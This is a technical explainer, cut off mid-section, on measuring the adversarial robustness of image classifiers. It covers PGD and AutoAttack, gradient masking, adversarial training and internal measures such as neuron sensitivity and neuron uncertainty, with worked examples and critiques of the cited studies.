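# Measuring adversarial robustness from inside a neural network, and using the measures to guide fine-tuning

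## Adversarial robustness and the case for looking inside the network

Adversarial robustness is how well a machine-learning model keeps giving correct answers when someone deliberately makes small changes to its inputs. Researchers have studied it mostly in image classifiers, where a change that few people would notice can turn a confident correct answer into a confident wrong one. They usually measure robustness by attacking the model and counting its mistakes. Other measures, taken inside the network, describe how far its internal signals move under attack, how much those signals vary, and how close an input is to the point where the answer changes. It is an open question how well these internal measures track robustness under strong attack, and whether training guided by them makes models harder to fool.

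### What happens inside an image classifier

An image classifier takes a list of numbers as input. Each image in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers, usually scaled to between 0 and 1. The network passes these numbers through a series of layers made up of neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of numbers from the previous layer, then applies a simple nonlinear function, often one that replaces negative results with zero. The result is the neuron's activation. In a convolutional network, the design used in most of this research, a neuron applies the same small set of weights at every position in the image, so its output is a grid of numbers called a feature map.

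Early layers tend to respond to edges and textures, and later layers to larger patterns. The output of a late layer, written as one long list of numbers, is called the feature vector and is the network's representation of the image. The last layer turns the feature vector into one score per class, called a logit, and the network's answer is the class with the highest logit. A function called softmax converts logits into probabilities without changing their order. The decision boundary is the set of inputs where the two highest logits tie, so a small change to the input can change the answer.

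Training sets the network's weights. A loss function measures how badly the network does on a labelled example, and the gradient of the loss is the direction of change in the weights that raises the loss fastest. The training program repeatedly moves the weights a small step in the opposite direction. Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model, and it can change all of the weights or only some.

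### How an attack works

An attacker uses the same machinery but leaves the weights alone and changes the image. Given an image x with the correct label y, an adversarial example is an image x′ that the model gets wrong, subject to the condition

‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

where ε is the perturbation budget and the bars stand for a norm, a way of measuring the size of a change. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single number in the image, and the ℓ2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance. The most common budget for CIFAR-10 is 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm. Image files store each colour value on a scale from 0 to 255, so the attacker may move every value by up to eight steps.

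A toy classifier with three inputs computes the score 2x₁ − 3x₂ + x₃ and answers "cat" when the score is positive and "dog" when it is negative. The input (0.5, 0.2, 0.3) scores 0.7, so the classifier answers "cat". An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 lowers the score most by lowering the two inputs with positive weights and raising the one with a negative weight, each by the full 0.1. The result is (0.4, 0.3, 0.2), which scores 0.1 and is still classified as "cat". With a budget of 0.15, the same attack gives (0.35, 0.35, 0.15) and a score of −0.2, which changes the answer to "dog". The score falls by six times the budget because the absolute values of the weights add up to 6, so the boundary is 0.7/6 ≈ 0.117 away from the original input in the ℓ∞ norm. In the ℓ2 norm the distance is 0.7/√14 ≈ 0.187, so a distance to the boundary is meaningful only when the norm is specified.

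If the classifier has 3,072 inputs, as for a CIFAR-10 image, each with a weight of size 0.01, the best attack at a budget of 8/255 shifts the score by 0.96. Random noise of the same size typically shifts it by less than 0.02, because most of the changes cancel. A model can therefore be robust to random noise and still fail under attack.

A real network is not linear, so the best direction changes as the image moves. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard attack, therefore takes many small steps. In the formulation of Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, the attack starts from a random perturbation δ within the budget and repeats

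δ ← proj(δ + α · sign(∇L))

Here ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, α is the step size, and proj trims any change that exceeds the budget. The attacks used during training take ten steps with α = 2/255 and a budget of 8/255.

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. Since PGD has settings that an evaluator can choose badly, most papers now also report results under AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) lists them. Two are versions of PGD, one that increases the ordinary loss and one that pushes the image towards particular wrong classes. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that moves the image across a decision boundary. The fourth, Square Attack, alters random square patches and needs only the model's outputs.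 An image counts as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under all four attacks.

Every figure of this kind is an upper bound, since a better attack can only find more errors. *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (Wang, Ai and colleagues, 2024) contrasts such testing with formal verification, which tries to prove that no perturbation within a given range changes the answer and so supplies a lower bound. The gap between attacks is often small. For example, Bartoldson and colleagues report accuracy about one point higher under their 40-step PGD than under AutoAttack. But the gap can also be large.

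### Gradient masking

Suppose the designer of the toy classifier rounds its score to one decimal place. The score now changes only in steps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. With no gradient to follow, PGD stays at its random starting point, which is nearly always on the "cat" side. At a budget of 0.15, the evaluator would record a success for the defence, even though the classifier still labels the input (0.35, 0.35, 0.15) "dog". Rounding makes the attack fail but leaves the decision boundary roughly where it was. This is gradient masking, a property of the model that makes gradient attacks fail without making the model robust.

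A mild, current example of overstated robustness is near the top of RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests defences with AutoAttack. The best CIFAR-10 model from Bartoldson and colleagues has a robust accuracy of 73.71%. MeanSparse, a method that adds an operator to a trained network to suppress small variations in its features, appears to raise that model's accuracy to 75.28%. But RobustBench also records the result of an attack adapted to the defence, which replaces the operator with a smoother function when computing gradients. Under that attack, accuracy is 73.10%, slightly lower than that of the model without the operator. For this reason, the maintainers list the best known estimate of robust accuracy beside the AutoAttack result and rank models by that estimate.

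A researcher who checks an internal measure against a weak attack may mistake a measure of masking for a measure of robustness. Masking can also distort a measure built from gradients. In the rounded classifier, the zero gradient would make the classifier look perfectly insensitive to changes in its input.

### Adversarial training and the present state of robust accuracy

The most widely used defence is adversarial training. At each step, the training program attacks the current model and trains it on the resulting adversarial examples. Formally, it looks for the weights that minimise the average worst-case loss within the perturbation budget, whereas ordinary training minimises the average loss on clean images. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that a training iteration with a ten-step PGD attack takes nine times as much compute as an ordinary one.

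Fine-tuning is one way to reduce the computation that adversarial training needs. Wang, Li and colleagues trained a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches, on shrunken images from ImageNet, which is much larger than CIFAR-10 and has 1,000 classes. After 200 epochs (passes through the data) with a one-step attack, the model's robust accuracy under 20-step PGD was 39.3%. Another 20 epochs at full resolution, with a three-step attack, raised it to 52.5%. Some of that gain must come from the higher resolution, but the short final stage still had a large effect. Any internal measure meant to improve fine-tuning has to beat plain adversarial fine-tuning of this sort.

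In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) surveyed the adversarially trained models on RobustBench. The 98 CIFAR-10 models at 8/255 average 53.44% accuracy under AutoAttack, and the 30 ImageNet models at 4/255 average 46.69%. The best ImageNet entry reaches 62.12%, with 78.80% on clean images, but it too uses MeanSparse, so its robust accuracy should be read with some caution. The newest models on the leaderboard date from 2024. That year, Wang, Li and colleagues reached 71.0% on ImageNet, well above the best leaderboard entry, with a billion-parameter network and about a billion training images. Small networks remain far behind. In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026), a form of adversarial training that takes little compute gives ResNet-18, an 18-layer convolutional network, 50.45% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

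Robust accuracy probably has a ceiling below 100%. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted curves to the robustness of networks of many sizes and predicted that accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images would level off near 90%, however much data and computing power one adds. In a small experiment, people also scored about 90% on images that AutoAttack had altered, because roughly one in ten no longer looked like its original label.

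### What a count of errors leaves out

Robust accuracy counts the inputs that a model still classifies correctly under attack, so a figure of 50% doesn't show which layer let the perturbation grow, or whether a single layer is at fault. It also doesn't show how close the surviving inputs came to failing. The toy input survived a budget of 0.1 with a score of 0.1, and it counts the same as an input that survived with a score of 50. An evaluator can recover some of this information by repeating the attack at a series of budgets, but this multiplies the computation. The figure can show that a model needs more work, but not what to change.

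There is a practical complaint as well. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy*, point out that robust accuracy depends on the choice of attack and norm, requires labelled test data that an outside auditor may not have, and costs a great deal of computing. AutoAttack took 5.4 hours on 1,000 inputs for one large ImageNet model. Their alternative checks whether the input gradient is concentrated where the image itself has edges and other structure. It ranked 14 models in 18.2 seconds on the same kind of processor. This is an attack-free measure, meaning that it requires no adversarial examples. It reads the gradient at the input and not the hidden layers, but the argument from cost carries over to any internal measure that also avoids attacks. (Some do not: neuron sensitivity, for one, starts from adversarial examples.)

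The score is faster than an attack but less accurate. Across eight test conditions, a version that used no known robustness results put about 84% of model pairs in the same order as strong attacks did, compared with 50% for guessing. That is good enough for a first screen before a proper attack, as Wang, Luo and colleagues propose, but not to replace the attack.

Much confusion about internal measures comes from using a single number for several purposes. There are at least four such purposes, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

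- Ranking models. The measure should put models in nearly the same order as robust accuracy under a strong attack, ideally across different architectures and training methods.
- Locating weakness. If the measure singles out a layer or a neuron as fragile, then repairing that part should help more than repairing some other part of the same size.
- Flagging fragile inputs. Within one model, the images that the measure marks as risky should fall to attack more often than the rest.
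- Steering training. A model fine-tuned with the measure should end up more robust than a model fine-tuned for just as long without it.

A measure that orders models well may still fail as a training target, because it may only be picking up a side effect of adversarial training. In many networks, for example, one can halve all the activations in a layer and double the weights applied to them. The activations then move half as far under attack, but the network's outputs stay the same. Training that rewards small movements could therefore shrink them this way without making the network more robust.

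### The framework of Guo and colleagues

The measures come from scattered papers. Guo, Bao and colleagues (2021), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation Framework for Deep Model Robustness*, collected many of them in a set of 23 metrics. They argued that new defences repeatedly showed high accuracy and were then broken by the next attack, partly because evaluations covered only model outputs. Some of the metrics describe the test data, measuring how visible the perturbations are and how much of the network's range of activations the test set exercises (neuron coverage). Others describe the model's behaviour, such as its accuracy and confidence under attack or its errors on blurred and snowy pictures. A smaller group describes the model's structure. It includes neuron sensitivity, the average change in a neuron's output between clean images and their adversarial versions; neuron uncertainty, the variance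 of a neuron's output; and Empirical Boundary Distance, an estimate of how far an image can move before the model's answer changes.

Guo and colleagues applied the metrics to a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and to its 50-layer relative, ResNet-50, on ImageNet, with further networks in a supplement. For each they compared a standard model, trained only on clean images, with versions that had gone through different defences:

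- PAT is adversarial training on PGD examples.
- TRADES adds a penalty when the model's predictions on a clean image and its perturbed version differ, with a weight that balances clean against robust accuracy.
- ALP, adversarial logit pairing, pulls the logits of the two versions together.
- AWP, adversarial weight perturbation, trains against worst-case changes to the network's weights as well as to its inputs.
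- Denoise, which appears only on ImageNet, adds blocks that filter noise out of the feature maps.

The accuracies that matter most for judging the internal measures are these, in per cent:

| Network and data | Training | Clean images | PGD (ℓ∞) | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | Standard | 89.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| | PAT | 78.7 | 35.1 | 34.5 |
| | TRADES | 75.8 | 36.7 | 35.5 |
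| | ALP | 74.5 | 39.8 | 37.7 |
| | AWP | 79.9 | 55.5 | 50.3 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | Standard | 82.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| | PAT | 74.2 | 5.5 | 0.2 |
| | TRADES | 40.6 | 4.4 | 0.1 |
| | ALP | 56.2 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| | Denoise | 62.0 | 6.8 | 1.5 |

The CIFAR-10 results give a usable ranking, with the standard model at the bottom, AWP clearly at the top and the other three within about three points of one another. Guo and colleagues describe TRADES as the most robust defence on small datasets for almost all attacks, although their own results put AWP nearly 15 points ahead of it under AutoAttack. They then report as a finding that TRADES has the highest adversarial accuracy but not the largest boundary distance. A test of whether an internal measure agrees with robustness should therefore use the reported accuracies rather than their description of TRADES.

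The ImageNet half is much less useful because no model there keeps more than 1.5% accuracy under AutoAttack, which leaves hardly any robustness for an internal measure to track. A weaker test would have hidden this. When Guo and colleagues tested the standard ResNet-50 on PGD examples built against a different network, it classified 70.6% correctly, but it got none right when the attack used its own gradients. Their tables also list no perturbation budget beside the scores, so the scores can be used to compare these models with one another but not with leaderboard entries at 8/255. That leaves five versions of one small network to check internal measures against, and three of them are nearly tied.

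## Neuron sensitivity, or how far activations move under attack

The most direct way to look for weakness inside a network is to compare each neuron's output on a clean image with its output on the attacked version. The reasoning is that a robust model should represent the two images in nearly the same way, so its neurons' outputs should barely change. *Interpreting and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks with Neuron Sensitivity* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2019) turned this comparison into a measure called neuron sensitivity. A journal published the paper in 2021, and Guo and colleagues used the formula unchanged in their framework.

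### The formula, worked by hand

For one neuron, with N clean images xᵢ and their adversarial versions x′ᵢ, the sensitivity is

σ = (1/N) Σᵢ (1/d) ‖F(xᵢ) − F(x′ᵢ)‖₁

F(x) is the neuron's feature map for image x, d is the number of entries in that map, and the ℓ1 norm is the sum of absolute values. So σ is the absolute change per entry, averaged over all entries and images.

Suppose a neuron has a 2 × 2 feature map. On a clean image its rows are (1.0, 0.0) and (2.0, 0.5), and on the adversarial version they are (1.4, 0.2) and (1.2, 0.5). The four entries change by 0.4, 0.2, 0.8 and 0, an average of 0.35. If the average change for a second image is 0.15, the neuron's sensitivity over the two images is the mean of 0.35 and 0.15, which is 0.25.

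The neuron sensitivity code in the security toolkit of MindSpore (2023), Huawei's machine-learning framework, averages each feature map before taking the difference, so rises and falls cancel. In the example, the two averages are 0.875 and 0.825, and the code would return 0.05 for the first image instead of 0.35. The code also sums over the images where the formula takes a mean, so a larger test set gives a larger result. Comparing reported values of neuron sensitivity therefore requires knowing which version produced them.

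Zhang and colleagues rank the neurons of each layer by σ and call the top 10% the sensitive neurons. They also define a sensitivity ratio, which divides the change by the size of the clean output:

ratio = (1/N) Σᵢ ‖F(xᵢ) − F(x′ᵢ)‖₁ / ‖F(xᵢ)‖₁

For the first image above, the ratio is 1.4/3.5 = 0.4, so the attack changed the neuron's output by 40% of its clean value.

### Why raw sensitivity cannot be compared across models

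The function that replaces negative numbers with zero has a name, ReLU (rectified linear unit), and a property that causes trouble for σ. For any positive number c,

ReLU(cz) = c · ReLU(z)

Take a layer with weights W and biases b that receives the input h, and let V be the weights of the next layer. Multiply W and b by c and divide V by c. The next layer then receives

(V/c) · ReLU(cWh + cb) = V · ReLU(Wh + b)

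which is what it received before. Every prediction stays the same, and so does every gradient with respect to the image, so an attack finds the same adversarial examples. But the outputs of the rescaled layer are all c times as large, on clean and adversarial images alike, and σ is therefore c times as large too. With c = 10, the neuron in the example goes from 0.35 to 3.5 on the first image. Its ratio is now 14/35, which is still 0.4, because c appears in both the numerator and the denominator.

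One can also choose a different c for each neuron in a layer. This changes the ranking by σ, so even the list of sensitive neurons within a single layer depends partly on scale.

Different kinds of training produce activations of different sizes, even without deliberate rescaling. Suri and Evans (2020), in *One Neuron to Fool Them All*, found that in VGG-19, a 19-layer convolutional network, adversarial training left more of the last-layer features at zero than ordinary training did. If an adversarially trained network has lower raw sensitivity, some of the difference may come from smaller activations. Comparisons between models should use the ratio, or at least report it beside σ.

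### How the change grows from layer to layer

Zhang and colleagues measured both quantities in a standard and an adversarially trained version of VGG-16, a 16-layer relative of VGG-19, on CIFAR-10. The standard model classified 91.1% of clean images correctly and 0.1% under a ten-step PGD attack at 8/255. The adversarially trained one scored 85.1% and 37.2%. Raw sensitivity was lower throughout the adversarially trained network, and the same held for two other architectures, one of them trained on 200 classes of ImageNet. The ratios show that scale cannot be the whole explanation. These are the values for the last four convolutional layers, with the budget in steps of 1/255:

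| Layer | Standard, ε = 1 | Standard, ε = 8 | Standard, ε = 8, after ReLU | Adversarially trained, ε = 1 | Adversarially trained, ε = 8 | Adversarially trained, ε = 8, after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv10 | 0.47 | 1.18 | 9.96 | 0.06 | 0.42 | 2.52 |
| conv11 | 0.65 | 1.42 | 9.12 | 0.10 | 0.62 | 3.22 |
| conv12 | 0.83 | 1.54 | 20.59 | 0.16 | 0.89 | 4.05 |
| conv13 | 1.08 | 1.88 | 15.83 | 0.11 | 0.66 | 8.24 |

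At conv13, the last convolutional layer, the change in the standard model is 1.88 times the size of the clean output, compared with 0.66 times in the adversarially trained model. The standard model's neurons there move further at a budget of 1/255 than the adversarially trained model's do at 8/255. In the standard model, the ratio rises with every convolutional layer, as a disturbance too small to notice in the image grows on its way through the network. Zhang and colleagues call this error amplification. Under random noise, the standard model's ratio instead peaks at the third layer, drops sharply and then climbs again.

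Their reading of the ReLU columns is less convincing. Because the ratio jumps after each ReLU and falls after the next convolution, they conclude that ReLU layers amplify the change and convolutional layers counteract it. But replacing negative numbers with zero never moves two numbers further apart, so the jump must come from the ratio's denominator, the neuron's size on the clean image. Suppose a neuron's two entries are (−3, 0.1) on the clean image and (−2, 1.1) under attack. Before the ReLU, the change is 2 and the clean size is 3.1, so the ratio is about 0.65. After it, the entries are (0, 0.1) and (0, 1.1). The change has halved to 1, but the clean size has fallen to 0.1, so the ratio is 10. A neuron whose output is near zero on clean images can therefore dominate an average of such ratios, and if its output is exactly zero, the ratio is undefined. This probably explains why the values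 after ReLU are so erratic. For example, at conv12 in the standard model, the ratio after ReLU is 20.60 at a budget of 2/255 and 17.29 at 7/255. The ratio solves the scale problem, but it is more reliable before a ReLU than after one.

The standard model's ratio also levels off as the budget grows. At conv13 it less than doubles between 1/255 and 8/255, while in the adversarially trained model it grows sixfold. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the standard model's intermediate layers remove noise. A simpler explanation may be that the attack has already succeeded. The standard model's accuracy is down to 20.6% at 2/255, and once an image's features look like those of another class, a larger budget changes them less.

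*A Data-driven Adversarial Examples Recognition Framework via Adversarial Feature Genome* (2018) also reported that the difference between clean and adversarial feature maps increased in deeper layers for every attack it tried. More recent work indicates that this growth is uneven. In *A Few Large Shifts*, Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025) divided the mean squared change per entry in each layer by that in the layer before. For 12 combinations of dataset and model, they used harmless image transformations to set an upper bound on this ratio for each step from one layer to the next. About 88% of attacked images exceeded the bound at one step or more, compared with under 4% of harmlessly transformed images. On average, the largest step accounted for 70% of the total amplification.

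Of these results, the rescaling argument affects only the 70% share. Multiplying a layer by c raises the amplification going into it and lowers the amplification coming out, which can change the share. The comparison with the bounds doesn't change, because the bounds come from the same network as the measurements and rescaling changes both equally. The evidence that attacks produce unusual jumps is therefore better than the evidence about how concentrated those jumps are.

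Guo and colleagues plotted mean raw sensitivity by layer for the standard and defended networks they compared. Models with higher accuracy under attack mostly had lower sensitivity. Guo and colleagues single out TRADES as an exception because it ranked high on accuracy but poorly on sensitivity. This is little evidence against the measure, because TRADES was nearly tied with two other defences on CIFAR-10, and a measure could easily rank the three differently. Some of the difference could also come from the scale of TRADES's activations, since the graphs show σ and not the ratio.

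### Do the sensitive neurons produce the wrong answer?

Zhang and colleagues attacked their standard networks with PGD aimed at a chosen wrong class and kept the images on which the attack succeeded. For each neuron in the layer just before the logits, they calculated its contribution to the wrong class by multiplying its activation on the adversarial image by the weight that connects it to that class's logit. They ranked the neurons by contribution and by sensitivity, then compared the two rankings with a rank correlation, which ranges from −1 to 1 and is 1 when the orders are identical and near 0 when they are unrelated.

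The correlation between neurons' rank by sensitivity and their rank by contribution was moderate, ranging from 0.36 to 0.53 across the ten CIFAR-10 classes, with a mean of 0.428. On ImageNet, more than half of 200 classes had correlations above 0.40. Squaring the CIFAR-10 mean gives 0.18, so one rank accounts for less than a fifth of the variation in the other. Zhang and colleagues also compared the top 20 neurons on each list by edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one list into the other, and report a mean similarity of 0.554. But by their formula, two lists of 20 with no neurons in common would score 0.5, so this figure is little evidence that the lists agree.

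Part of the correlation comes from how the two quantities are defined. Both include the activation on the adversarial image, so a neuron that the attack strongly activates will tend to score high on both. Contribution also includes what the neuron already added to the wrong class's logit on the clean image, before any attack. Rescaling a neuron changes its sensitivity but not its contribution, so the correlation also depends on the scale each neuron acquired in training. A cleaner test would multiply each neuron's change in activation by the difference between its weights for the wrong class and the right one.

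In the suppression test, Zhang and colleagues multiplied the outputs of the sensitive neurons in the standard VGG-16 by a factor β between 0 and 1. As a control, they did the same to an equal number of other, randomly chosen neurons, averaging three draws. At β = 0.95, the two versions had similar clean accuracy, and the one with damped sensitive neurons did somewhat better under attack. The result reversed as β fell further, and at about 0.7, damping the sensitive neurons had destroyed clean accuracy, while the control network could still classify images.

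The sensitive neurons are also important for ordinary classification, so an engineer cannot make a network robust by damping them. It is harder to judge how much of the difference between damping these neurons and damping random ones comes from sensitivity itself, because neurons with large activations tend to have high raw sensitivity, and damping them removes more of the signal. A control group with matched activation sizes would separate the two effects, but the random control doesn't.

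### The reverse definition

Suri and Evans use the name "neuron sensitivity" for something else. They change the neuron directly, without an adversarial image, and ask how large the change must be before the prediction flips. For neuron i and image x,

Δ(i, x) = the smallest |δ| for which adding δ to the neuron's output changes the predicted class

A high Δ-value means a neuron of low sensitivity, so the scale runs in the opposite direction from σ.

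For the features that feed the logits, Δ has an exact formula. Let y be the predicted class, k a rival, l the logits and W the last layer's weights. Adding δ to feature i raises the rival's logit by δ·W(i,k) and the predicted class's logit by δ·W(i,y). The two logits tie when

δ = (l_y − l_k) / (W(i,k) − W(i,y))

and Δ is the smallest such change, in absolute size, over all rivals. If the predicted class leads by 3 and the feature's weights are 0.5 for the rival and −0.1 for the predicted class, the feature has to rise by 3/0.6 = 5. A feature with weights of 0.2 and 0.1 would have to rise by 30.

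Suri and Evans tested whether an attacker can exploit features with low Δ-values. For each image, they picked one feature and searched for a perturbation that would give the same output as moving that feature alone by Δ. Against a standard VGG-19 on CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255, targeting the single most sensitive feature succeeded on 34.1% of images. Trying each of the 16 most sensitive features in turn succeeded on 99.9%, the same as ordinary PGD. On a standard ImageNet network, targeting a single feature succeeded on 98.1% of images at half that budget. For adversarially trained networks, the success rate generally fell as Δ rose, as expected, but only among the 400 or so of the 512 features with the lowest Δ-values. The rest hardly vary on any image, so their Δ-values refer to changes that no image is likely to cause.

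Δ therefore carries some information about which features within a model are exploitable, but it was much less useful for comparing models. The distribution of Δ-values looked similar in the standard VGG-19 and in an adversarially trained one, although PGD fooled the first on 99.9% of images and the second on 50.7%. This makes sense because Δ measures how far a feature has to move, not how far an attacker with a fixed budget can push it. Adversarial training seems to work mainly by changing how far the attacker can push the feature, which σ is meant to measure.

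Δ has the same scale problem as σ, since multiplying a feature by c and dividing its outgoing weights by c multiplies Δ by c. Suri and Evans encountered a version of this problem when they trained a network to raise its Δ-values directly. The network tended to inflate its logits or shrink its weights, so they had to change the objective.

Pruning gave a result much like that of the suppression test. Removing sensitive features was meant to improve robustness, but removing the most sensitive 20% lowered clean accuracy by nine points and robustness by three. Removing nearly half of the features, starting from the least sensitive, made almost no difference. The two papers define sensitivity in opposite directions, but in both, the classifier depends on the sensitive units.

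### Comparing which neurons are active

A coarser approach records only which neurons are active on each image and ignores how far they move. Kuang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *FGAA*, average each feature map in a layer to a single number and count a neuron as active if its number is at least e⁻² (about 13.5%) of the largest one. With A for the set of neurons active on the clean image and A′ for the set active on its adversarial version, the overlap ratio is

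OR = |A ∩ A′| / |A ∪ A′|

Suppose four neurons average 1.0, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.05 on a clean image. The threshold is 0.135, so the first two are active. If the averages under attack are 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1, the threshold is 0.122 and the first three are active. Two neurons are active in both cases and three are active in at least one, so the overlap ratio is 2/3.

Rescaling a whole layer leaves the overlap ratio unchanged because the threshold scales with the activations, but rescaling individual neurons can change it. The ratio also doesn't capture movement that stays on one side of the threshold. If a neuron goes from 0.5 to 5 and remains active throughout, the ratio stays the same unless the increase raises the threshold enough that other neurons no longer count as active.

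Kuang and colleagues found that adversarial training nearly doubled the overlap in the last layers of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for the two classes they examined, birds and frogs. They also compared nine defences and concluded that higher overlap goes with higher robustness, provided the overlap is high in several respects at once. For example, a defence that suppresses whole channels had high overlap when they compared activity across positions in the image, but weaker overlap across channels. Its accuracy under 20-step PGD fell from 53.53% at its best point in training to 46.56% at the end.

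The robustness figures behind this conclusion need care. Kuang and colleagues report 53.09% for their TRADES model under 20-step PGD and 60.77% under AutoAttack, but AutoAttack is the harder test and should give the lower figure. Until someone explains this discrepancy, there is good evidence that the overlap ratio separates standard from adversarially trained networks, but little that it can rank defences. Pu, Song and Wang (2025), in *NCCR*, present a related metric, the neuron cover change rate, for assessing single inputs as well as models. They report good results on image and speaker recognition.

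### The attack is part of the measurement

Neuron sensitivity and the overlap ratio both compare clean images with adversarial ones, so their values depend, sometimes heavily, on the attack used to make the adversarial images. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) used sparse autoencoders, small networks that break a layer's activations into a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. In the fourth and last stage of a ResNet-18, PGD examples activated 2.8 times as many features as clean images did. Examples from FGSM (the fast gradient sign method), which takes a single step, activated only 1.02 times as many. The two attacks were much more alike in the earlier stages, where they increased the number of active features by 10% to 40%. Counting active features is different from measuring σ, but a researcher who used FGSM would have found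 almost no disturbance in the last stage.

Gradient masking makes this worse. When PGD gets stuck at its starting point, as it did on the rounded toy classifier, the pairs differ only by random noise, so the activations barely change and the model appears both internally stable and robust. Neuron sensitivity therefore can't independently check a suspicious robust accuracy if both come from the same failed attack. Pairs built against a different network can cause a similar error.

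Which neurons are sensitive also depends on the attacker's target class. Zhang and colleagues repeated their analysis with ten target classes and found that the lists of sensitive neurons were much the same in early layers but differed a lot in late ones. A list of sensitive late-layer neurons made with one target class may therefore miss neurons that matter for another.

Even a strong attack gives only a lower bound on how far a neuron can move. PGD changes the input to increase the loss, and it moves a given neuron only as far as that helps increase the loss. An attack designed to move that neuron could push it further within the same budget. A reported value of σ should at least come with the attack, number of steps, budget, norm, and any target.

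### What movement under attack can reveal about cause

Some connection between movement and error follows from arithmetic. Write z for the feature vector of a clean image and z′ for that of its adversarial version. For the rival class k to overtake y, the change in features has to close the gap between their logits:

Σᵢ (W(i,k) − W(i,y)) · (z′ᵢ − zᵢ) ≥ l_y − l_k

The left side is at most the biggest weight difference times the total movement ‖z′ − z‖₁. So for rival k to win, the last features must move in total by at least the gap divided by the biggest weight difference. This bound equals the smallest Δ-value of any feature for that rival. In the earlier example, the gap is 3 and the biggest weight difference is 0.6, so the features must move by at least 5 in total.

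Activations can move a lot without changing the prediction. Suppose two features have weight differences of 0.6 and −0.6, and an attack raises both by 10. The total movement is 20, four times the minimum, but the gap stays the same. Only movement along the direction that separates the classes changes the gap, while σ adds up absolute changes regardless of direction. Two networks with the same sensitivity can therefore differ in robustness, even when scale isn't a problem.

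Comparing standard and adversarially trained networks can't show whether lower neuron sensitivity causes robustness, because any side effect of adversarial training will also differ between them. Zhang and colleagues conclude that adversarial training improves robustness by making neurons less sensitive, but their data fit equally well with the explanation that it makes the network rely on patterns that are hard to perturb, and that neurons become less sensitive as a result. Reducing sensitivity on purpose would be a better test, and Zhang and colleagues attempt this with their training method, Sensitive Neuron Stabilizing.

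There is also direct evidence that the layer whose activations move most need not be the one that makes the network vulnerable. In *Identifying Layers Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks*, Siddiqui and Breuel (2021) took trained VGG and ResNet networks, reset some of the layers to random weights and retrained only those. Retraining the late layers of a standard network on adversarial examples did not make it robust, but retraining the early layers did. In a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, most of the gain came from the first seven layers. Conversely, retraining just the first two blocks of a robust network on clean images removed its robustness but barely affected its clean accuracy. On ImageNet, the middle layers also mattered.

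In the standard VGG-16 of Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, the ratio rises towards the end of the network. The two findings are compatible if early layers let in a disturbance that later layers enlarge. A large ratio at conv13 would then show where the damage is easiest to see, and someone who used it to choose which layers to repair could wrongly start with the later ones.

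## Neuron uncertainty and neuron coverage

A researcher can calculate neuron uncertainty and neuron coverage by running the network on any set of images, attacked or not, and recording the activations, whereas neuron sensitivity requires pairs of clean and adversarial images. Uncertainty and coverage are therefore easy to add to an evaluation, but their names overstate what they measure. Neuron uncertainty has little to do with the network's confidence in its predictions, and coverage depends on the test images as much as on the network.

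### The formula for neuron uncertainty

Guo and colleagues define the uncertainty of a neuron over n images as

U = (1/n) Σᵢ variance(F(xᵢ))

F(xᵢ) is the neuron's output for image xᵢ, and the variance of a set of numbers is their average squared distance from their mean. Each term involves only one image, so the variance must be taken over the entries of that image's feature map. The formula therefore measures how unevenly the neuron responds across each image.

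The clean feature map in the neuron sensitivity example, with rows (1.0, 0.0) and (2.0, 0.5), has a mean of 0.875. Its entries differ from that mean by 0.125, −0.875, 1.125 and −0.375, so its variance, the average of the squared differences, is 0.547. If the neuron outputs 3.0 at every position on a second image, its response is much stronger, but the variance is zero because all the entries are the same. The neuron's uncertainty over the two images is the mean of the two variances, or about 0.273.

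The variance could instead be taken across images, which would measure how much the neuron's response changes from one image to the next. In the example, the neuron averages 0.875 on the first image and 3.0 on the second, so the variance across images would be 1.129. If a neuron has the same uneven map on every image, U is positive but the variance across images is zero. The reverse is true if the neuron's map is flat on every image but its level changes between images.

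The printed formula also fails for any neuron that outputs a single number. Neurons in a fully connected layer have no feature maps, so U is zero for all of them in every model. U is also zero throughout a ResNet's feature vector, because the network averages each of its last feature maps down to one number before it computes the logits. The measure gives no information about the layer that the classification directly depends on, unless the researcher switches to variance across images, which is a different quantity.

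Scale is a worse problem for neuron uncertainty than for neuron sensitivity, because rescaling a layer by c multiplies sensitivity by c but U by c².

### Variance between models

Guo and colleagues motivate the measure by noting that model uncertainty commonly comes from predictive variance. But predictive variance normally means disagreement between models. One way to measure it is to train several networks from different random starting points (an ensemble) and compare their predictions on the same image. Another is to use dropout, which switches off random neurons so that each pass through one network gives a slightly different prediction.

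For example, if three networks give "cat" probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the variance is 0.107. If all three give 0.5, the variance is zero, although every one of them is completely undecided between "cat" and "not cat". Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks*, explain this difference with two sources of uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, as when someone who knows nothing about mushrooms has to judge whether one is poisonous. More knowledge reduces it, and variance between predictions is a common way to measure it. Aleatoric uncertainty is inherent in the task, as when a handwritten "5" looks just like an "S". The usual measure of it is the entropy of the predicted probabilities,

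H = −Σ p log p

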